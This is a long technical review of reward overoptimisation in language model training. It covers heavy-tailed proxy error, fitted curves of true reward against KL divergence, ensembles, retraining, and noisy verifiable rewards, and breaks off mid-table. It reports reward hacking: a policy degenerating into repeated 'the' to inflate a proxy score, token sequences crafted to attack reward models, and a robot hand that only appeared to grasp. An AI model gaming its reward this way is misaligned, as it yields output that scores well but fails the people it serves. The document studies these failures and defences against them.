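The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > t) of exceeding a high threshold t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so that e^(ct) · P(X > t) grows without limit for every c > 0. Log-normal distributions, Student's t distributions and power laws such as P(X > t) = t⁻² are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

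Light and heavy tails differ greatly at high thresholds. A normal variable exceeds 10 standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws. A variable with P(X > t) = t⁻² exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and 1,000 once in a million.

### What a heavy tail permits

Kwa and colleagues first proved that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a KL limit does not bound the average score. However high the target average and however small the KL limit, some distribution within the limit exceeds the target.

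The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of all scores above it to c/t. These scores all exceed t, so they add at least about c to the average. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t rises.

With c = 10, the costs are as follows:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if P(X > t) = t⁻² | KL if P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
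|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the last row, scores above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹² under the power law. Raising this to 10⁻⁵ gives a KL divergence of 10⁻⁵ · log(10⁷), or 0.00016 nats, less a small correction for the other answers. The average score rises by at least 10, and the actual rise is about 20 because scores above a million average two million. The chi-squared divergence of these policies is about 100 at every threshold, so a chi-squared limit would not have this loophole.

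With an exponential tail, a higher threshold does not reduce the KL divergence needed for a given gain. Raising the average score by 10 takes at least 7.6 nats, which is achieved by stretching the whole distribution. With normal scores, a gain of 10 standard deviations takes 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues' second theorem shows that for all light-tailed scores, a KL limit also limits the average score, and the possible gain tends to zero as the limit does.

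Their third theorem applies the heavy-tail result to language models. A language model builds its answer one token at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore raise the probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor.

In the example, such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy in 99,999 answers out of 100,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its true return can differ from the base policy's by at most about 0.00001, even though its proxy return is 20 points higher. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy return is arbitrarily high but the true return is no better than the base policy's.

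"Catastrophic" here means that the optimised policy is about as good as the base policy, so its regret is as large as it was before training, not that optimisation does harm. A KL limit does protect against harm to some extent. For true rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that K nats of KL can lower the true return by at most √(K/2). A limit of 0.02 nats therefore allows a loss of at most 0.1, but at 2 nats or more the inequality guarantees nothing. Even with 1 nat, a bad answer that the base policy gives once in 10,000 times can become 16 per cent of the output.

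### What light tails and independence guarantee

A limit on the proxy return does not show that the true return rises. To show that it does, Kwa and colleagues also assume that the error is independent of the true reward. They prove that if both are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the true return under KL-penalised training grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

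The optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(score/β), which equals e^(true reward/β) · e^(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the two factors act separately, so the true rewards of the policy's answers have the same distribution as if training had used the true reward with the same β. The error adds to the KL divergence without reducing the true reward.

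The theorem requires the error's tail to be lighter than every exponential, as a normal distribution's is, which is a slightly stronger condition than light tails. If the tail is exponential, e^(error/β) has an infinite average once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists.

### Selecting answers above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues found the same divide in a different model of optimisation, in which the policy picks at random among the answers that score above a threshold. They again assume that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error X instead has a tail so light that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows,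 and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that half of the base policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The share of good answers among those above the threshold is then:

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Error with P(X > t) = t⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
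| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 50.5% |

To pass a threshold of 100, a good answer needs an error above 99 and a bad answer needs one above 100. Under the power law, the two errors are almost equally likely, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality. Under the normal distribution, an error above 99 is vastly more likely than one above 100, so nearly all the answers that pass are good.

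Neither theorem covers exponential error. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does so for best-of-n, assuming a bounded true reward and independent error. As n grows, the true return approaches the maximum if the error is normal, levels off below it if the error has exponential tails, and returns to the base policy's average if the error has power-law tails.

Heavy tails can therefore make the true return rise and then fall even when the error is pure noise. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. In most cases, the true rewards varied twice as much as the error. With normal error, the true reward kept rising. With log-normal or Student's t error, it began to decline at around 100 or 1,000 draws in five of six cases. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose significantly.

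A test can end before the decline appears. Gui and colleagues saw no decline within 512 draws when they simulated errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is formally heavy-tailed but close to normal. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the decline appeared at every level of correlation they tried.

### Whether training finds such policies

The KL theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. An answer with a base probability of 10⁻¹² would appear about once in a trillion samples, so training is unlikely to sample it by chance. But training can reach such an answer gradually if slightly unusual answers already score slightly higher.

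Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model, Pythia 1B. They used a reward model as the true reward, and created a proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They note that the result depends on the training settings, and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

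Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small reward model and made its scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs. This leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so best-of-n would still select the same ones. Under KL-penalised training, however, the true reward, as estimated by a stronger reward model, rose at first, but the size of the scores alone was enough to make it collapse.

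Rényi penalties, a family that includes a function of the chi-squared divergence, punish large increases in probability more heavily than KL penalties do. With them, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a Rényi limit prevents the average proxy score from growing without limit, but this does not guarantee any gain in true reward.

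### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both, and 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling. The small model's scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

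Random samples provide little evidence about extreme scores, so the study also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same KL, a policy could instead give only answers from the top 1 in 600,000 of the chatbot's ordinary answers, which would raise the score far more. This is good evidence against an exploit of that kind that greatly raises the score at low KL, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

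Light-tailed scores also do not prove that the error is light-tailed, since heavy tails in the error and the true reward could cancel out. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely.

Later work mostly agrees about ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, had six recent reward models score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. They fitted standard distributions to the scores on one dataset. A skewed normal distribution, which is light-tailed, generally fitted better than a plain normal one. But a skewed Student's t distribution, which is heavy-tailed, fitted about as well, so the fits do not settle whether the scores are light-tailed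 or heavy-tailed.

(The term itself can mislead here. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate tails prompt by prompt, but they call scores heavy-tailed when many answers lie close to the top of a bounded scale. This is a different property from the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorems.)

Tails may also change during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a recent reward model by feeding it raw token sequences instead of readable text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked model's scores kept rising, while a second reward model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. A light tail on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that the tail will stay light on the answers a policy learns to give under strong optimisation.

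No sample can rule out a problem further up the tail than it reaches. Gui and colleagues proved that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the result of best-of-n by at most n·δ times the range of the true reward. If the reward model misjudges only the top-scoring millionth of answers, the defect can change the result by at most 0.1 per cent of that range with 1,000 draws, but it may dominate the result with a million.

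### When the error depends on the true reward

Independence is probably the weaker of the two assumptions. Kwa and colleagues concede that it does not seem to hold in practice, and suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues' curves fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have exactly the right score. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level, and its error is always light-tailed. Selecting answers above a threshold gives the following averages:

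| Threshold | Average true reward of selected answers |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

At high thresholds, nearly all the selected answers are mediocre with a large positive error, because noise doesn't raise the scores of excellent answers. The limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the noisy answers, those near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to pass. The counterexample still works, since with independent error of this kind the average would grow without bound. The late recovery has little practical value, as only about 1 answer in 2 million scores above 10.

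Results can be worse if the error varies most for bad answers. Gui and colleagues proved that with normal error whose spread depends on the true reward, best-of-n selects answers from the true-reward level with the largest spread as n grows. If that level is below the base policy's average, optimisation does worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where the true reward declined, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

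Yano and colleagues found signs of this pattern in real scores. In about 71 per cent of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger variance. With normal scores, best-of-n then improves at first, because of the averages, and later gets worse, because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. Their rough formula for where the wrong answers catch up is

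n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 3 points, this gives about 90 draws when the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and about 65 million when they are 1.5 and 1. So a real difference in variance can have no effect at any practical n. With one of the stronger reward models, accuracy over all problems rose from 33 per cent at 32 draws to 39 per cent at 8,192, but on the problems where best-of-n did harm, it fell from 16 to 5 per cent.

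Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per prompt, which is a modest level of optimisation. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. In one of the six, accuracy peaked at 2 answers per prompt and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32.

### Bounded rewards

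Bounding the score of each answer is a simple remedy for heavy tails. If scores span a range of B, the proxy return can rise by at most B·√(K/2) under a KL limit of K nats, so it can no longer grow without limit while the divergence stays near zero. The range has to be narrow for this to be useful. At a KL limit of 0.00015 nats, the maximum gain is 0.09 if the range is 10, but still in the thousands if the range is a million.

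It also matters whether the designer bounds each answer's score or the average score. Kwa and colleagues consider training that applies a bounded function to the average. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can raise the average enough to earn nearly the full bounded reward while hardly moving from the base policy. All near-optimal policies then achieve almost nothing.

Capping scores at a fixed level gives all answers above the cap the same score. A fully optimised policy then chooses among them as the base policy would, which is equivalent to selecting above a threshold. In the example with good and bad answers, a cap of 2 under power-law error keeps the share of good answers at 80 per cent, whereas unlimited optimisation without a cap would return it to 50. Under normal error, the same cap holds the share at 87 per cent when it could have approached 100 without one. Capping is therefore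 a good choice only if the designer distrusts high scores. A smooth function that compresses the scores without creating ties makes no difference to best-of-n.

Capping rewards introduces an error of its own when extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with capped rewards has no reason to care how far a gain or loss goes beyond the cap.

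A cap also does not help when the error depends on the true reward in a way that gives bad answers high scores. The rare bad answer in the previous section, for example, still had the highest score after capping.

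## Measured curves of true reward against optimisation

A developer who knows nothing about a reward model's errors can still measure their effect by optimising against the model increasingly hard and recording the true reward. This would take a very large number of ratings from human judges, so in the experiment that founded this line of work, Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

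### Two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain in gold score over the base policy closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between methods and between reward models. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty, written λ below.) Without the β term, the gain would keep growing in proportion to d, as it does when the error is independent Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers so unlike the training data that the proxy's scores no longer track the gold scores.

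The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training, but the team kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

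### How far past the peak a policy can go

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, where the slope α − 2βd is zero. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, a best-of-n policy can reach twice the distance of the peak, or four times its KL divergence, before it loses the whole gain.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·log d − β. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and equals βd there. It falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance at the peak and e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence.

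Neither multiple depends on α or β. If x is the distance as a multiple of the peak's distance, the policy has x(2 − x) of the peak gain under best-of-n and x(1 − log x) under reinforcement learning:

| KL as a multiple of the peak's KL | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
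| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

A policy loses less true reward by stopping at half the peak's KL than by continuing to twice the peak's KL, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should aim slightly below their best estimate of it.

For best-of-n, the tolerance is much greater when measured in draws than in KL, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. If the true reward peaks at 100 draws (3.6 nats), continuing to about 3,750 draws loses 17 per cent of the gain, and losing all of it takes about 5 million draws. The last figure is an extrapolation, because it corresponds to 14.5 nats and the experiment reached only 10.

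### What moves the peak

β fell smoothly as reward models grew, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For best-of-n, α also varied with size. If α stays the same and β halves, the peak gain doubles and occurs at four times the KL.

In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, but the peak is very sensitive to β. If α/β is 3, reducing β by a tenth almost doubles the KL at the peak and raises the peak gain by 26 per cent. A small error in estimating β can therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one.

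More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Guessing gives a test loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

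Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They compared only two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

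At any given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How much reward a nat of KL buys

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n partly because training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, such as its choice between two equally good phrasings, and these changes add to the KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

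Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how much reward any method could gain for a given KL. The exact solution π of KL-penalised training satisfies log(π/b) = score/λ − constant, where b is the base policy. Averaging this equation over π gives KL(π‖b), and averaging it over b gives −KL(b‖π). Subtracting one from the other leaves

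gain in score = λ · [ KL(π‖b) + KL(b‖π) ]

For normal scores with standard deviation σ, both divergences equal σ²/2λ², which gives the σ√(2·KL) from the previous section. The square root in the fitted formulas therefore follows from the scores being normal and need not hold for other distributions.

On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit at every KL tested, although it needed almost 10,000 draws at the high end of the KL range. Three common training methods fell well short of the limit, even after an extensive search for good settings. The tests measured the reward that the methods optimised, so the results show how efficiently each method uses KL, not how well the policy does on the true reward.

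By the same algebra, the true gain from training on a proxy equals the covariance, under the base policy, between the true reward and the weight e^(proxy/λ), once that weight is divided by its average. A developer with access to true rewards can therefore predict the whole curve from base-policy answers, before any training. About 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, but more were needed when λ was small. Because the estimate relies on a sample, it can miss the rare, overrated answers that cause a collapse.

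A proxy's error in scoring an answer has an exponential effect on that answer's probability. An answer that the proxy overrates by 3λ becomes about 20 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored answers, and halving λ with the same error raises that factor to about 400. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss from using a proxy as growing exponentially with the reward error and with 1/λ, but the loss levels off if the true reward is bounded.

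### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). By the equation above, any policy π is the exact solution for the score λ·log(π(y)/b(y)), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy to fit the comparisons.

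This does not prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of λ for each. Their stand-in for the true reward was the model's win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. With all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. When λ was small, so that the policy could move far, it usually performed best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

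The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain is gone at 7.4 times the peak's KL. Under the best-of-n formula, it is gone at 4 times, which is the safer figure to plan with.

There is no separate reward model here for the policy to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons do not determine a single policy. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives them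 equally rarely and nearly always gives the third answer, which no annotator has seen. In a small artificial problem, all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. The bound that Aouad and colleagues published in September 2026, already mentioned in connection with coverage, supplies one. With M comparisons and K nats, the gain is at most

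σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is again the standard deviation of the true rewards and p the share of answers relevant to a prompt. In short, the gain scales as √min(log M, K). The proof bounds the gain once by the KL budget and once by the data, and the smaller bound applies.

For the KL budget, the proof uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of its exponential's average under the base policy. The quantity here is t·(reward − μ), where μ is the average reward and t is any positive number. The base policy chooses answers without knowing their rewards, so the average of the exponential is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

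gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K).

On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers in the data are relevant to the prompt, and the best estimate of every other answer's value is μ. Let L be the lead of the best relevant answer in the data over μ, or zero if all the relevant answers are below μ. The gain is at most the expected value of L. Since e^(tL) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(value − μ)) over the relevant answers, its mean is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). This gives the same bound as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

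A simple procedure comes close to the upper bound. It compares every pair among √(2M) answers, which takes about M comparisons and ranks them all. For each prompt, it then draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and returns the highest-ranked. For large M and K, the gain is about σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by number of comparisons won achieves the same rate.

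A factor of √2 in the gain still leaves the right amount of optimisation very uncertain. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the procedure can use 6.7 nats of optimisation, while the upper bound would justify 13.3. For best-of-n, these correspond to about 2,100 and 1.6 million draws respectively.

The law also implies severely diminishing returns to data. If the number of comparisons, M, limits the gain, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which takes about M⁴ comparisons. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 10^16, more than anyone could collect.

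To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts as the number grew. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 further prompts with 8,192 answers each, using both best-of-n and the exact solution of KL-penalised training, which they approximated from the same answers. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score at any strength of optimisation. In a second set of runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6 per cent of these differed from the exact labels.

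They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M). The fits explained the following shares of the variance in peak gold score:

| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | f = √log M | f = log M | f = √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion | exact | KL-penalised | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

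The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant with either kind of label, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The two forms are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of √log M against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4 per cent of its total rise.

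Outside that range, the choice of function matters a great deal. If the gain were proportional to log M, doubling it in the example would take M² comparisons (100 million) instead of M⁴ (10^16). Both doubling rules assume that the gain is proportional to the function, but the fits include a free constant a, so they do not test that assumption.

The experiment also departs from the theory's assumptions. The test prompts were new, so the answers to them were not among those compared in training. The theory assumes no generalisation between answers, so read literally it allows no gain on these prompts. "Answer" could instead mean a type of answer that recurs across prompts, but nobody knows how many types there are. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, and in the experiment they were not. The experiment therefore supports the slow growth of the curve much better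 than it supports the theory's explanation for it.

### Ensembles of reward models

If using more data is so inefficient, a developer might instead train several reward models on the same data and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using five proxies of 44 million parameters each and a gold model of 7 billion. The proxies differed only in the random seed for their final training, which set the output layer's starting values and the order of the data. Because human annotators agree with each other only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, they also ran the experiment with 25 per cent of the labels deliberately wrong.

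They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (half the variance of the five scores). With best-of-12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. The lowest score and the disagreement penalty prevented any visible decline. The mean did not prevent it under noisy labels, because one reward model that greatly overrates an answer can pull the mean up.

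In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, removing the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet two reward models built on different language models disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. On the summarisation task, best-of-n with their largest reward models had the following win rates against the base policy, as judged by a still larger reward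 model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% |
| Mean of five built on the same language model | 87.3% |
| Mean of five built on different language models | 90% |

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so reward models trained with it can have different zero points for the same prompt. Combining their scores by taking the lowest or the median can then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

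Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to roughly 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors easy to avoid. The members had learned similar associations from the data and extrapolated them in the same direction to answers far outside it, so there was no disagreement between their scores to penalise.

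Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a matching result. As an ensemble grows to n members, the true return of a policy trained on their mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the average of infinitely many such models, and the difference shrinks as 1/√n. Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, half of which is common to all the models. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.77, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.71. Five members therefore provide most of the reduction possible from averaging, and making the members differ is more useful than adding more of them.

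Different training lengths may also explain why the two experiments had conflicting results. Coste and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning after 3,000 steps in most runs, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly until the policy stopped changing, which gives shared errors more time to appear.

### Retraining the reward model

Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the optimised policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted the effect from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

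k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd·log k. With this extra term, the earlier calculation gives a peak k times as far away and k times as high. Four rounds would quadruple the largest possible gain, which seems implausible, and the team expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters and a policy with 410 million, and collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, as long as the policy restarted from the base policy each round. Most of the improvement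 came in the first three rounds.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, and its advantage was largest between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though the reward model had no more data than in the first round. So the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number, which is consistent with coverage arguments. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no clear benefit over using the latest one when the models were small, but with larger models it did almost as well as training on all the comparisons.

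The prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, but restarting from the base policy worked better. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy and kept the amount of data constant, the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. The formula can account for this. A round adds to the gain only if it stops before e times the distance at which its gain peaks. If it goes further, it ends with a loss, which the next round inherits. Starting from a point between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point helped on average, but the runs that had declined most did not recover.

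Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores first moved closer together, then apart as the policy's outputs became less like those in the latest comparisons.

### What a gold model leaves out

In all these experiments, another AI model measured the true reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setting omits one source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The human judges approved, so a gold model that copied their judgements perfectly would have scored it highly too.

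The gold model may also share errors with the proxies, which would hide part of the decline. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared two evaluators. Their main one was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When a different language model judged the answers instead, the win rate under reinforcement learning fell more often as KL increased. True reward, as people would judge it, therefore probably peaks earlier than a curve of gold scores suggests, though how much earlier is unknown.

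A gold model can also score an answer wrongly. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At 10 draws the answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At 100 draws it was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. At 30,000 draws it was a description of a pothole that damages passing vehicles, which scored 0.55, more than the right answer. A curve of gold scores would show the change from the sponge to the pothole as an improvement.

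## Random mistakes and exploitable mistakes in training rewards

A riddle with a known solution does not need a reward model. A short program could compare each answer with "a sponge", and the pothole answer would have earned no reward. Developers train language models on mathematics and programming in a similar way, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

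Checkers too can pass a wrong answer (a false positive), such as a program with a bug that the tests don't cover, or fail a right one (a false negative), such as "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". In some experiments, training worked well even though the checker was wrong 40 per cent of the time, while in others it collapsed even though the checker at first passed very few wrong answers. The main difference is whether the checker's mistakes depend on what the answer looks like.

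### Mistakes at a constant rate

Suppose the checker passes every wrong answer with probability a and fails every right answer with probability b, whatever else is true of the answer. If r is the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

expected reward = (1 − b)·r + a·(1 − r) = a + (1 − a − b)·r

Averaging over a policy's answers gives the same relation between its proxy return and its true return. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the proxy return is 0.2 plus half the true return. A policy that is right 40 per cent of the time passes 40 per cent of the time, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time passes 60 per cent. The proxy return rises by only half as much as the true return, but it is a shifted and rescaled copy of it, so full optimisation still leads to the best policy.

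If a + b equals 1, right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the reward contains no information about which answers are right. If a + b is greater than 1, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much such mistakes slow learning. They studied GRPO, a common training method that draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, the average result for right answers exceeds that for wrong answers by

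gap = (1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of answers that pass. The larger the gap, the faster training moves probability from wrong answers to right ones. The formula gives these gaps:

| Share of right answers | No mistakes | a = 0.2, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 0.2 | a = 0.2, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
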